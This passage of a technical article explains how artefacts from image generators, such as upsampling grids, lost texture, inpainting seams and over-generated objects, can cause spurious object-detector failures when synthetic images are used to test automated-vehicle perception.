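# Generator artefacts and spurious detector failures in synthetic test images

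## What makes a detector failure spurious

An object detector is a perception model that takes a camera image and reports the objects in it, each with a class (car, pedestrian, traffic cone), a box and a confidence score. Automated vehicles rely on detectors, so engineers want to know which situations make a detector fail before a vehicle encounters them. Because road recordings contain few rare situations, many engineers also test on images from a generator, a model that makes a picture from a description or edits an existing one.

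An artefact is a feature of a generated image that comes from how the generator works rather than from the scene in the description. Examples are a leg that merges into the kerb, a shadow that falls towards the sun, or a coat with a fine repeating pattern that no fabric has. If an artefact causes the detector to miss a pedestrian, the failure is spurious, because a camera on the road will not record that artefact. The vehicle has a problem if the scene itself caused the miss.

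### The test loop

A test starts with a description of a scene, such as "a pedestrian crosses a two-lane road at dusk". The generator produces an image from this description and a latent code, a list of numbers that sets details the description leaves open, such as the coat, the clouds and the state of the asphalt. The detector processes the image, and a program compares its output with a reference label, which records what the image should contain and where. A mismatch counts as a misdetection, whether it is a missed object, a wrong class, a badly placed box or a reported object that is not there. A search then uses the result to choose the description or latent code for the next test.

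Sorokin and Friedl (2026), in *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding*, define a search-based testing problem by four parts: the system under test, a domain of number vectors that each represent one scene, a fitness function and an oracle. The oracle returns failure or no failure. The fitness function returns a graded score, so the search can distinguish near misses from comfortable passes and build its next scenes from the near misses. Their search is a genetic algorithm that changes single features of a scene, swaps features between scenes and favours the scenes with the worst answers. They tested vision-language models, which answer questions about a picture, on rendered car interiors, so their failure rates do not carry over to detectors on generated images, but they do show the effect of searching. With the oracle's threshold at 0.8, Gemini-2.5-Flash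 failed on 15.2% of the searched scenes and 1.5% of randomly drawn ones.

A search for failures can also use features described in words. *SeFaR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) starts with coarse features such as the colour of the vehicle in front, has an image editor vary them, and goes into finer detail wherever the edits cause failures. With one driving model, this led from "colour" to blue, green and teal, and teal was not on the engineers' original list. The finding that teal causes failures depends on the edit having changed only the colour, a condition that Mozumder and colleagues state.

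Neither loop determines why a test failed. A failure caused by a generator artefact gets the same score as one caused by fog, so searches can drift towards artefacts.

### How the generator makes the image

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks that train against each other. The generator turns a latent code into an image, and a discriminator estimates whether an image is real or generated. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) writes the simplest version as a game with one value function V, the discriminator's payoff:

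$$\theta^{(G)*} = \arg\min_{\theta^{(G)}} \max_{\theta^{(D)}} V(\theta^{(D)}, \theta^{(G)})$$

Training searches for the generator parameters that give even the best discriminator the lowest payoff. After training, the generator makes an image from a latent code in one pass, without the discriminator. The objective requires only that the discriminator classify images as real, and it contains no physics or rule about what a pedestrian is.

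A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced latent diffusion, which does this on a compressed version of the image to save computation. According to the survey *Diffusion Models in Medical Image Inpainting* (2026), an encoder compresses each training image, the training procedure adds noise to the compressed version, and a network learns to predict that noise. To make a new image, the network starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise over a few dozen steps, guided by a text prompt, and a decoder then expands the result into pixels. The starting noise serves as the latent code.

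Inpainting repaints part of an existing image. The model takes the image, a mask that marks which region to keep, and a prompt for the rest. In *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024) use it to keep the road from a driving simulator and paint new surroundings, such as a dust storm. In latent diffusion, the decoder generates the whole image, so the kept region matches the original exactly only if the software pastes the original pixels back in.

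Zarei, Jutras and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Rare Failure Modes in Autonomous Vehicle Perception Systems*, put inpainting into a test loop with a real object detector. They keep a car, truck or drone from a seed image, let Stable Diffusion generate the environment, and adjust the noise ε at each denoising step in the direction that raises the detector's error:

$$\epsilon_{\text{optimized}} = \epsilon + \alpha \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{od}}}{\partial z_t} \cdot \frac{\partial z_t}{\partial \epsilon}$$

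Here L_od is the detector's loss, z_t the partly denoised image in compressed form and α the step size. Of the images Zarei and colleagues generated, 6.58% caused a detection failure. They argue that any error must come from the environment, since the object has not changed. This is true, but the environment includes everything the generator produced around the object, both the fog in the prompt and the uneven road markings and unnatural objects that they found in some of their images.

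### What the safety standard means by a trigger

Engineers who test for the road look for functional insufficiencies, as defined in ISO 21448 (International Organization for Standardization, 2022). The standard covers hazards that arise even though no part of the vehicle has broken, for instance because the software perceives its surroundings wrongly. A functional insufficiency is a gap in the system's specification, or a limit of its technical capability, that contributes to hazardous behaviour when a triggering condition activates it. A triggering condition is a "specific condition of a scenario" that makes the system react and so contributes to hazardous behaviour or to a failure to deal with foreseeable misuse. In the standard's example, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The circumstance that leads to the confusion is the triggering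 condition, and the system's poor classification is the insufficiency.

The standard defines a scenario as a sequence of scenes, and a scene as a snapshot of the environment (weather, light, road, people and vehicles). An artefact is not part of that environment, so it cannot be a triggering condition, however reliably it makes the detector fail.

A misdetection caused by the scene is not enough to establish a triggering condition. ISO uses a separate term, output insufficiency, for one component's wrong result, which may or may not lead to hazardous behaviour depending on the other components. For example, a radar may still detect a pedestrian that the camera missed. The standard also allows the term "potential triggering condition" where nobody has yet established the effect, and this term fits a suspicious scene from a generated image until someone has checked it. ISO lists the 2022 edition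 as due for revision, so the wording may change.

### Removing the artefact and keeping the scene

A detector failure is spurious if a generator artefact causes it. We can test this by removing the artefact, keeping the scene the same, and checking whether the detector still fails. Let M(s, a) be 1 if the detector fails on scene s with artefact a and 0 otherwise, and let M(s, 0) be the corresponding value for the same scene without the artefact. The failure is spurious if M(s, a) = 1 and M(s, 0) = 0.

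Editing an image without changing the scene is difficult. When Sorokin and Friedl tried image-editing models to make their renderings more photographic, the models could change the position of the driver's arms or move the camera from a frontal to a side view. A detector that recovers after such an edit may be responding to the new pose or viewpoint.

If the detector stops failing when engineers remove an artefact and change nothing else, the failure depended on that artefact. If the detector still fails, they can rule out only the artefact they removed, because the new image usually comes from a generator too and may contain another fault that nobody has noticed.

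Photographing a real version of the scene is a better way to tell whether a failure is spurious. Sorokin and Friedl rebuilt 53 of their rendered scenes in a real car, with three participants and a doll for the baby, which took up to six hours. They compared the model's answers feature by feature and sorted them into four groups: right on both images, wrong on both, right only on the rendered one, and right only on the real one. The last group fits the pattern of a spurious failure. Results for the rendered and real images agreed on 89% of the features. That figure includes features the model got right both times, and the sample mixed passing and failing tests, so it is not the share of failures that also occur in a real car. Rebuilding thousands of dusk crossings with live pedestrians is impractical, so engineers must rely on indirect controls for most road scenes.

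### One missed pedestrian, four explanations

Take a generated image of a pedestrian crossing at dusk, in which the detector reports nobody.

A detector may miss a pedestrian whose dark coat hardly stands out from wet asphalt. This failure is genuine, because the detector would also miss the pedestrian in a clean image of the same scene or in a photograph.

A generator may leave a faint grid across a pedestrian's coat. If the detector misses the pedestrian even at noon but finds the same pedestrian without the grid, the failure is spurious because the grid caused it.

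A failure can also be spurious because the reference label is wrong. If the prompt mentions a pedestrian but the generator paints an empty crossing, a label copied from the prompt counts the detector's correct output as a miss. Labels that a second model produces from the finished image also contain errors. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) describes automatic boxes for edited vehicle images, which the researchers still had to check for false and missing boxes and correct.

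In the remaining case, the detector misses the pedestrian only when the dusk and the grid occur together. With either one alone, its confidence stays high enough to report the pedestrian.

| Explanation | Dusk, artefact | Dusk, no artefact | Noon, artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine failure | missed | missed | either |
| Spurious failure | missed | found | missed |
| Artefact and hard scene together | missed | found | found |
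| Wrong reference label | nobody to find | comparison invalid until someone corrects the label | comparison invalid until someone corrects the label |

The causal test alone would classify the combined case as spurious, because the failure disappears when the grid is removed. Only the noon image distinguishes it from a purely spurious failure, so that image is worth generating. Suppose the grid lowers the detector's confidence from 0.55 to 0.45 and the threshold for reporting an object is 0.5. Although the grid is an artefact, the detector's margin at dusk is narrow even without it, and sensor noise or a raindrop on the lens might also push the confidence below the threshold. The generated image does not prove that they would, but it gives the engineers a reason to test them, and dusk remains a potential triggering condition.

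### Realism, validity and label preservation

Engineers usually screen generated images for realism, validity and label preservation before they trust a failure, and these properties are easy to confuse. Realism is whether the image looks like a photograph. Validity is whether a person can recognise it as belonging to the detector's intended input domain. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, illustrate the difference with a digitally altered dog, which may look extremely unrealistic but still be recognisable as an animal. An image can also be realistic but invalid, such as a photograph of a kitchen given to a detector for pedestrians on the road. Label preservation is whether the image still shows what its reference label records.

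Riccio and Tonella had 220 people judge images from five test tools for image classifiers. One task used small pictures of house numbers, all of which should have shown a 5. People accepted 90% of the images from Sinvad, a tool that changes one number of the latent code at a time, as house numbers, but only 9% of those valid images still showed the 5. Every one of them counted as a classifier failure by construction, so about nine in ten of these failures were judged against a label that no longer matched the picture. Across all five tools, the average share of preserved labels was 38%. These classifiers work on tiny crops, and the rates for whole road scenes may be quite different, but edited road scenes can also look valid while no longer matching their original labels. Baresi and colleagues show an edit that bends a straight road to the left. The result is still a recognisable road, but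 the original steering command is wrong for it.

An image can have all three properties and still contain the artefact that caused the failure, because none of them concerns where a pattern of pixels came from. In the dusk example, the picture may look like a photograph, everyone would call it a road scene, and a pedestrian stands exactly where the label has one, but the coat has a grid on it that is too faint for anyone to notice.

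Automatic scores for realism do not close this gap. *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks* (2021) reports that 16.79% of an older GAN's church pictures and 40.91% of its bedroom pictures had visible artefacts, and that the discriminator's score did not track how defective a picture was. Zarei and colleagues found that images that caused failures did not differ significantly from those that did not in how closely they resembled the seed photograph, and took this as support for their realism. But such measures summarise a whole picture, so a flaw along one outline barely changes them. Zarei and colleagues also used heat maps and found that an unnatural object had drawn the detector's attention in only 3.97% of the failures. Glaring oddities therefore probably explain few of their failures, but the count leaves out any fault that a viewer would not recognise as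 an unnatural object.

### The two costs of error

Engineers who mistake a spurious failure for a genuine one try to repair a weakness that does not exist. They collect dusk recordings, retrain the detector and delay a release. Retraining on the faulty images can also do harm, because the detector can learn features of the fault that do not hold for real images. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* gives this as the reason for discarding pictures with invented vehicles, deformed outlines or missing parts.

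The opposite mistake is to discard a genuine failure as a rendering fault. The detector then keeps missing people in dark coats, while the test records list the case as explained. This mistake is harder to notice than wasted engineering time, because the hazard may not show up until a vehicle meets it, so an unexplained failure should count as undecided rather than spurious. This rule adds work, since a run of 100,000 images would leave about 6,600 failures to sort at the failure rate Zarei and colleagues measured.

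## Texture and frequency artefacts

In the dusk example, the generator may place the pedestrian correctly but render the coat's texture incorrectly. The coat can have too much fine detail, in the form of a faint grid, or too little, so that it has no weave and looks as smooth as the asphalt behind it. Both faults can come from the layers that enlarge a small array of numbers into a full image.

### Spatial frequency

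Spatial frequency is how quickly brightness rises and falls across an image. An evening sky has mostly low frequencies because its brightness changes gradually from one part to the next, while railings and knitted fabric have high ones. *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition* (Frank, Eisenhofer and colleagues, 2020) explains that edges also need high frequencies, because slow waves cannot add up to a sudden change between neighbouring pixels. The finest pattern that pixels can hold alternates between light and dark at every pixel.

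The discrete Fourier transform measures how much of each frequency a signal contains. For one row of N pixel values x(0) to x(N−1), it is

$$X(k)=\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}x(n)\,e^{-2\pi i kn/N}$$

X(0) is the sum of the values, so it reflects overall brightness. For k up to N/2, the size of X(k) gives the strength of a wave that completes k cycles across the row. The remaining values mirror these, so k = N/2 is the highest frequency.

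In photographs, power falls roughly with the square of the frequency, so a wave with ten times the frequency has about a hundredth of the power. A weak regular pattern at high frequencies therefore stands out in the spectrum even when nobody can see it in the picture.

### How enlargement creates a grid

The StyleGAN generator that Frank and colleagues studied turns 100 numbers into an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Generators do this in stages, and most stages double the width and height. One way to double a row is to insert a zero after every value and let a filter fill the gaps. Zhang, Karaman and Chang (2019), in *Detecting and Simulating Artifacts in GAN Fake Images*, derived what the zeros do to the spectrum. Let x_up(2n) = x(n) and x_up(2n+1) = 0. Only the even positions contribute to the transform, so for k from 0 to 2N−1

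$$X_{up}(k)=\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}x(n)\,e^{-2\pi i k(2n)/(2N)}=\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}x(n)\,e^{-2\pi i kn/N}=X(k \bmod N)$$

The last step holds because the exponential repeats whenever k increases by N. The longer row's spectrum is therefore two copies of the original, placed end to end. The brightness term, usually the largest in a photograph, reappears at k = N, the highest frequency in the longer row.

A flat row of four pixels, 1, 1, 1, 1, has the Fourier transform 4, 0, 0, 0. Inserting a zero after each pixel gives 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, whose transform is 4, 0, 0, 0, 4, 0, 0, 0. The second 4 is the coefficient of the wave that alternates at every pixel, so the flat row now has the finest stripes possible at that resolution.

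Upsampling that inserts zeros between pixels creates a high-frequency copy of the image's spectrum, which the next filter has to remove. Nearest-neighbour upsampling fills each gap with the value before it. This restores a flat row exactly but works less well on a row that varies. If the original row holds a wave of one cycle over four pixels, the enlarged row also contains a false wave with three times the frequency and 41% of the strength of the true one. Linear interpolation, which fills each gap with the mean of its two neighbours, reduces this to 17%.

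In a transposed convolution, training sets the weights of the filter. Each input value adds a weighted copy of itself to several neighbouring outputs (the kernel), and the starting point moves by a fixed step (the stride) from one input to the next. With a kernel of 3 and a stride of 2, the first input contributes to outputs 0, 1 and 2, the second to outputs 2, 3 and 4, and so on. Four inputs give these counts:

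| Output position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Away from the ends, the outputs alternate between receiving two contributions and one. With equal weights, a flat input becomes 2, 1, 2, 1. In two dimensions, the row and column counts multiply, so neighbouring pixels receive 4, 2 or 1 contributions and form a checkerboard. *Improving Feature Stability during Upsampling* (Agnihotri, Grabinski and Keuper, 2023) attributes the grid artefacts of transposed convolutions to this uneven overlap.

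Training can cancel the pattern. If the three kernel weights are a, b and c, a flat surface of brightness 1 gives a + c at the overlapping positions and b at the others, so the stripe disappears when a + c = b. The weights ½, 1, ½, which perform linear interpolation, satisfy this. With a kernel of size 4 and a stride of 2, every position receives the same number of contributions, but unequal weights can still produce a stripe.

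Each upsampling stage that doubles the resolution also enlarges the patterns left by earlier stages, so a stripe from the last doubling repeats every two pixels and one from the doubling before it repeats every four. Zhang and colleagues found spectral peaks corresponding to a four-pixel period in a face image from a generator with two upsampling layers.

### How smoothing removes detail

Bilinear upsampling interpolates linearly in both directions. It suppresses the false copies but also weakens genuine detail. The finest wave in the original row comes through at half strength relative to overall brightness. Later layers can add detail back, but they may not learn to.

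In *On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models*, Schwarz, Liao and Geiger (2021) tested generators without a discriminator. They trained a generator to reproduce ten images from ten latent codes and compared the results with the originals pixel by pixel. The images had spectral peaks at about 10% and 80% of the highest frequency. With bilinear upsampling, the generator reproduced the higher-frequency peak poorly throughout training. Its final images had a peak signal-to-noise ratio (a measure of closeness to the original, where higher is better) of 21.1, compared with 30.7 for nearest-neighbour upsampling and 38.6 for zero insertion.

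The zero-insertion version learned both peaks at about the same speed but made a large error at the highest frequency, as the derivation predicts. When Schwarz and colleagues added a penalty on errors in the spectrum, this error disappeared, while the bilinear version stayed at 20.9. Training can therefore avoid a checkerboard if the loss penalises it. In a GAN, the discriminator supplies that loss, and Schwarz and colleagues found that the discriminator gives poor guidance at frequencies where the image has little power. Photographs have little power at high frequencies, so GAN training corrects faults there only weakly.

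### What a latent autoencoder discards

A latent diffusion model adds a second source of loss, because its autoencoder compresses the image. The encoder typically reduces each side by a factor of 8, so one latent cell represents 8 × 8 pixels with three colour values each, or 192 numbers. *Pixel-Perfect Depth* compares the autoencoders of Stable Diffusion 2 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, which store 4 and 16 numbers per cell, giving compression ratios of 48:1 and 12:1.

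A pedestrian 16 pixels tall and 6 pixels wide covers two latent cells, one above the other, if the figure lines up with the cells. Each cell holds 4 numbers, so 8 numbers must describe the head, coat and legs together with the strip of road beside them. The limit is slightly less strict than this count suggests, because neighbouring cells also hold some information about the figure. A pedestrian 160 pixels tall covers 20 rows of cells, so the same compression removes far less of what identifies a person.

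The encoder cannot store every thread of a coat, so the decoder has to estimate the missing detail. Basic variational autoencoders (VAEs) produce blurry images because they train on squared error, and when several textures fit the same latent values, their average gives the smallest expected error (Shirvani, 2026, *Image Generation Models*). Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues added a perceptual and an adversarial loss to counter this in latent diffusion. These losses make the output sharper, but the decoder then has to fill in a plausible texture where the original is missing.

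AEROBLADE, a forensic method by Ricker, Lukovnikov and Fischer (2024), relies on this loss of detail. It passes an image through the autoencoder and measures how much the image changes, using a distance based on the internal activations of an image classifier. Photographs change more than generated images, especially in complex regions, because a generated image has already come out of the decoder and the autoencoder can reproduce nearly all of it. The method uses the smallest change over several autoencoders. On images from seven latent diffusion models, it reached a mean average precision of 0.992, where 1 means that every generated image ranks ahead of every photograph.

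Using more numbers in the latent does not entirely remove the problem. *Pixel-Perfect Depth with Semantics-Prompted Diffusion Transformers* (2025) passed depth maps through both Stable Diffusion autoencoders and found stray points along object edges in each case. The result shows a weakness at sharp transitions, but because depth maps are not photographs, it does not measure damage to a coat or a face.

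### Traces in current generators

*Beyond Spectral Peaks* (2025) reports spectral peaks in images from all the generators it covers, with spacing that varies by generator. Photographs that have only passed through a generator's autoencoder show similar artefacts, which suggests that the decoder is a source. *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (2026) also attributes the peaks of diffusion models to the final decoding, but finds further traces at low frequencies. Blurring an image weakens the peaks but may leave these low-frequency traces, so it does not reliably remove everything the generator added.

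*S^2F-Net* (2026) reports that diffusion models lack the clusters of high-frequency energy typical of GANs. This may be compatible with findings of spectral peaks in diffusion images. Researchers who look for peaks often subtract a denoised version of the image first, which removes most of the scene and leaves weak patterns visible. A peak in that residual may be too faint to show up in an average spectrum of whole images. If so, current diffusion models still leave periodic traces, but fainter ones than the GANs of 2019 did.

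*Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) describes an unnatural rise in power at the highest frequencies, including in generators whose last upsampling stage inserts no zeros. It attributes the rise to harmonics added by nonlinear activations. For example, a layer that cuts off the negative half of a smooth wave creates corners, which contain higher frequencies.

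Inpainting can spread such traces beyond the repainted region. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) found a grid-like pattern across the whole image after standard inpainting. Pasting the original pixels back outside the repainted region roughly halved the spectral difference on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs, from 11.47 to 5.89 on the paper's scale. On a set of indoor scenes, it reduced the difference by a factor of twelve.

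Better-looking images do not necessarily have better texture. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) generated training images for 200 object classes with thirteen models released between 2022 and 2025, then tested the resulting classifiers on real photographs. Some classifiers used only patches of 9 × 9 pixels and so depended on texture, while others used only estimated depth maps, which contain shape but no surface detail. The performance gap between these classifiers and those trained on photographs was much larger for texture than for shape, and newer models degraded texture and high-frequency detail more. The images were reduced to at most half their generated width before training, so faults confined to the finest pixel pattern are unlikely to explain the gap.

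### Why a vision model reacts

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos and colleagues (2019) showed people and convolutional networks pictures that combined the outline of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People mostly classified the pictures by shape, while networks trained on the ImageNet photo collection mostly classified them by texture. If a person's coat has the wrong texture, such a network loses part of its evidence for a person, even if the coat's outline is perfect.

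Yin and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, added a wave of a single frequency to test images and recorded the error rate for each frequency. A classifier trained normally on small images was robust to waves at the lowest frequencies but made many more errors at other frequencies. Training with added noise made it more robust at high frequencies. Two models can therefore respond differently to the same grid pattern, depending on their training.

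Both experiments concern classifiers. A detector also has to find the object and fit a box to it, and can use context such as a crossing or a pavement. Some evidence suggests that fine detail matters more to a detector when the object is small. *From Spatial to Spectral* (2026) finds that high frequencies dominate tiny objects and decay quickly as a detector's layers reduce the resolution. In *Adaptive Spectrum-Aware Feature Disentangled Network for Small Object Detection* (2026), heat maps show high-frequency features responding mostly to smaller objects and mid-frequency features to larger ones such as storage tanks. These heat maps are weak evidence about detectors in general because they are illustrations and come from a network designed to separate the frequency bands.

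The size effect is partly geometric. Many detectors work with feature maps at an eighth, a sixteenth and a thirty-second of the image's resolution. A pedestrian 16 pixels tall spans two cells on the finest map and half a cell on the coarsest. If the pedestrian's coat has no usable surface detail in the input, the coarser maps cannot add it.

### Measurements on object detectors

Jeong, You and Kim (2026) provide the most direct measurements in *TOGBench*, although their images show aerial scenes instead of streets. They ran three detectors on 500 photographs and on generated versions with the same objects in the same places. The photographs contained 4,459 labelled objects with a median size of about 12 pixels.

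They first degraded real scenes with blur, JPEG compression and noise. The detection score fell as each was made stronger. Blur removes high frequencies and leaves everything else in place, so losing fine detail is enough on its own to make a detector worse on objects of this size. The test does not establish how much blur would match the loss in a latent autoencoder.

The results on generated scenes are harder to interpret. The share of objects that the detectors found was about 36% lower on scenes that FLUX.1-dev generated from a layout of prescribed object positions than on real scenes, averaged over the benchmark's object classes. Faulty rendering could explain missed objects, but the generator may also have left an object out, which makes the reference label wrong.

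Jeong and colleagues reduced the shortfall from 36% to about 15% by giving object regions more weight in training and strengthening the influence of the layout during generation. They did not change the autoencoder, so it can account for at most the remaining 15 or so points, and some of those may still come from objects the generator omitted. When a detector misses a tiny pedestrian in a generated image, engineers should first check that the pedestrian is there.

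The layout was weak because the generator processes its latent cells in groups that cover 16 × 16 pixels, and more than half of the objects in the training data were smaller than one group. Generating at twice the resolution and then shrinking the image reduced the shortfall only from 36% to 32% and took almost five times as long.

*Compressing Sensor Data for Remote Assistance of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) compares a car detector's output on camera images with its output on VAE and GAN reconstructions of the same images. The detector found fewer cars in some reconstructions than in the originals, and more in others. At the same file size, the GAN reconstructions gave better detection. The scenes were identical, so reconstruction alone can raise or lower the number of cars detected. The models were built to compress video for a remote operator, some at very low data rates, so their error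 rates are weak evidence about the autoencoder of a current image generator.

### Why a forensic trace need not cause a failure

A peak in the spectrum or a high score from a forensic tool is weak evidence that an artefact caused a misdetection, because forensic tools and detectors combine evidence in different ways. Suppose a decoder raises and lowers alternate pixels by 1 grey level, and the random variation from pixel to pixel has a standard deviation of 5. If a tool that knows the pattern adds it up over N pixels, the pattern contributes N and the random variation about 5√N, a ratio of √N/5. This ratio is about 102 for an image of 512 × 512 pixels, which makes the trace unmistakable, but only about 2 for a pedestrian of 16 × 6 pixels, even with a tool designed to find this exact pattern.

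To cause a failure, a generator trace also has to push the detector's confidence past its decision threshold. A grid that lowers confidence by 0.01 causes a miss only for pedestrians who would otherwise score less than 0.01 above the threshold, but a forensic tool would flag the grid in all the other cases too.

A faint pattern may still affect a detector. Adversarial attacks change a network's output with perturbations that people can hardly see. An attacker computes these perturbations from the network's own gradients, whereas a decoder's grid forms independently of the detector. The grid's effect therefore depends on whether the detector happens to be sensitive to it, which cannot be determined from the grid's strength alone.

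In *Déjà VAE*, Pandey (2026) examined how long traces of an autoencoder persist through the layers of a general-purpose vision model. He trained small classifiers on the model's internal features to separate photographs from their autoencoder copies, with blurred photographs as a control for lost sharpness. Classifiers using features from the middle layers flagged 98% of the copies, while those using features from the final layer flagged 50%, so much of the trace had faded before the model's output. This is only partly reassuring, because many detectors use features from intermediate layers to find small objects.

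Pandey's results also show how slight a forensic trace can be. His method caught 94 to 100% of generated images at a 5% false-alarm rate when he used the exact decoder that had produced them, but only 7 to 42% when he used nearly identical versions of that decoder. A difference that small can change the result of a forensic test without affecting whether a pedestrian is recognisable.

Generated images can be easier for a vision model to classify than photographs. Yamaguchi and Fukuda (2023), in *On the Limitation of Diffusion Models for Synthesizing Training Datasets*, found that a classifier trained on photographs was more confident on diffusion images, which tended to show typical examples of each class. The images were tiny and the diffusion model had no latent autoencoder, so the result may not hold for road scenes. It does rule out the general claim that being generated makes an image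 harder to recognise.

The pattern left by a generator's upsampling may never reach the detector, because software often resizes the image first. Averaging each pair of pixels turns the stripe 1, 0, 1, 0 into a uniform 0.5, 0.5. Keeping every second pixel turns it into 1, 1, which also removes the stripe but changes the brightness. A coarser stripe such as 1, 1, 0, 0, from an earlier upsampling stage, becomes 1, 0 if the averaged pairs line up with it, and survives at full strength. In Pandey's tests, one resize followed by JPEG compression, or a mild blur, lowered the scores of the trained forensic classifiers by 19 to 27 percentage points. An engineer who suspects a grid should therefore look for it in the resized image that the detector receives.

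## Object boundaries, shadows and lighting

Many test images are only partly generated, for example when an engineer inpaints a pedestrian into a road photograph. Even if the pedestrian's coat has a convincing texture, the inpainted region may not match the surrounding photograph in its edges, sharpness or lighting.

### How an edited region comes to differ

In latent diffusion, the software reduces the mask to the coarse grid of latent cells, so the repainted area can extend several pixels past the outline the engineer drew. If the software then pastes the original pixels back outside the mask, a small difference in colour or noise between them and the decoder's pixels creates a step, called a mask seam, along the mask's outline around the new object. Software that repaints a square crop of a larger photograph and pastes the whole square back can leave another seam along the square's border.

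Resizing the crop for inpainting can make the new object blurrier or sharper than the rest of the image. If the model works at 512 × 512 pixels, a 1,024 × 1,024 crop has to be shrunk by half and enlarged again afterwards, so the new object has no detail finer than about two pixels, while the road beside it may. A 128 × 128 crop is first enlarged fourfold, which makes the road look soft, but the model may still paint an object with crisp edges. After the crop is shrunk again, the object's outline can be sharper than any edge the camera's lens recorded.

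When Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) painted unusual objects into street photographs for *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, some early results were unrealistically sharp. Giving the model a 512 × 512-pixel frame around the object, instead of the whole photograph, made the results smoother and reduced computing time. For a second set of photographs, they chose the frame size based on the box around the object being replaced: 512 pixels a side for boxes of at least 256 pixels, 256 for medium boxes and 128 for the smallest. They enlarged the smaller frames to 512 pixels before inpainting. Running 80 denoising steps and leaving a 32-pixel margin around the mask reduced artefacts at the boundary.

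### Whether a seam creates or hides an object

A closed outline helps distinguish a real object from the road. A seam around a painted region could therefore make a detector report an object where there is none, or help it find a painted object when it would miss the same object in a photograph.

Mütze and colleagues checked this with Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary detector that looks for whatever a text prompt names. They replaced the real object in each photograph with something that was not an object and gave the detector the prompt "object on the street".

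| Content placed on the road | Images | Reported as an object |
|---|---|---|
| White oval | 179 | 175 |
| Grey oval | 179 | 162 |
| Patch copied from elsewhere on the road | 16 | 1 |
| Failed inpainting that shows only road | 21 | 0 |

Grounding DINO evidently reports a featureless shape if it contrasts with the road. The copied patches had hard edges but little contrast, and the failed inpaintings had whatever seam inpainting normally leaves. Almost none of these produced a false object, so the seam alone seems to be a weak trigger for this detector. However, the sample is small, and finding none in 21 images is compatible with a true rate of up to about 13%.

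The full experiment supports the same conclusion. With the prompt "object", Grounding DINO returned 10.5 boxes per photograph that matched no reference box and 9.7 per inpainted image, so inpainting did not increase their number. Many of these boxes may be on real cars and signs, because each image had a reference label for only one object.

Mütze and colleagues also noticed that painted objects were often brighter than the street. When they replaced the brightest pixels with the average colour of the surroundings, the detector's confidence mostly stayed about the same or rose in the examples they looked at, but they give no counts.

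Detectors can miss objects that have been cut out of one photograph and pasted into another. Every pixel comes from a camera, so the texture is genuine, but the outline, lighting and surroundings may be wrong. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) pasted an elephant into an image of a living room and moved it around. The detector missed the elephant in many positions and labelled it a chair in one. It also stopped detecting a cup and a book elsewhere in the room, and relabelled a chair as a couch.

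They then moved pasted objects across 29 photographs in 5-pixel steps and compared the detector's boxes for the original objects before and after. They counted a position as affected if the average overlap between the old and new boxes fell below 0.5. This happened in 20.6% of positions, and in 4.5% of those where the pasted object covered none of the original detections.

Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest abrupt edges as one cause of these errors, along with partial occlusion, unusual combinations of objects and the way detectors pool information from neighbouring pixels. They did not repeat the test with smoothed edges, so their results don't show how much the edges contributed. The elephant had the same cut edge in every position, including those where the detector found it, so the edge alone was not enough to cause the errors. Similar errors appeared when they copied an object to another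 place in the same photograph, where the object and background match in camera and sharpness.

Another of their tests shows that pixels next to an object can change the class a detector assigns to it. The detector labelled a partly hidden cat a zebra, and blanking everything outside the cat's box did not change the label. When they also blanked the pixels inside the box that did not belong to the cat, the label changed to "cat". Adding random noise outside the box then changed it to "dog". The test included no seams or false shadows, but these would lie in the same area around an object.

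Detectors can also learn to depend on the seams around pasted objects. *Cut, Paste and Learn* (Dwibedi, Misra and Hebert, 2017) trained detectors on images with pasted grocery products and tested them on real kitchen photographs. Mean average precision was 65.9 with raw edges in the training images. It rose to 73.7 when the training set contained each scene with several kinds of blending, so that the edge no longer helped to identify the product. A detector that relies on seams may do well on test images that contain them and worse on the road, in which case the artefact hides a genuine failure.

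A smoother edge does not guarantee a better image. When Dwibedi and colleagues used only Poisson blending, which smooths the edge and adapts the object's lighting to the background, the score fell to 58.4. *DeePaste* (2021) reports that Poisson blending often hides large parts of the object.

### Objects that outgrow their outline

Some test tools keep a car and have the generator paint everything around it, which is called outpainting. The generator may then extend the car beyond its original outline. Boreiko, Hein and Metzen (2023) call this over-generation in *Identifying Systematic Errors in Object Detectors with the SCROD Pipeline*. In their example, a standard Stable Diffusion inpainting model turns a sedan into a bigger vehicle.

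Over-generation affects the box first. The test program compares the detector's box A with the reference box B by their intersection over union:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

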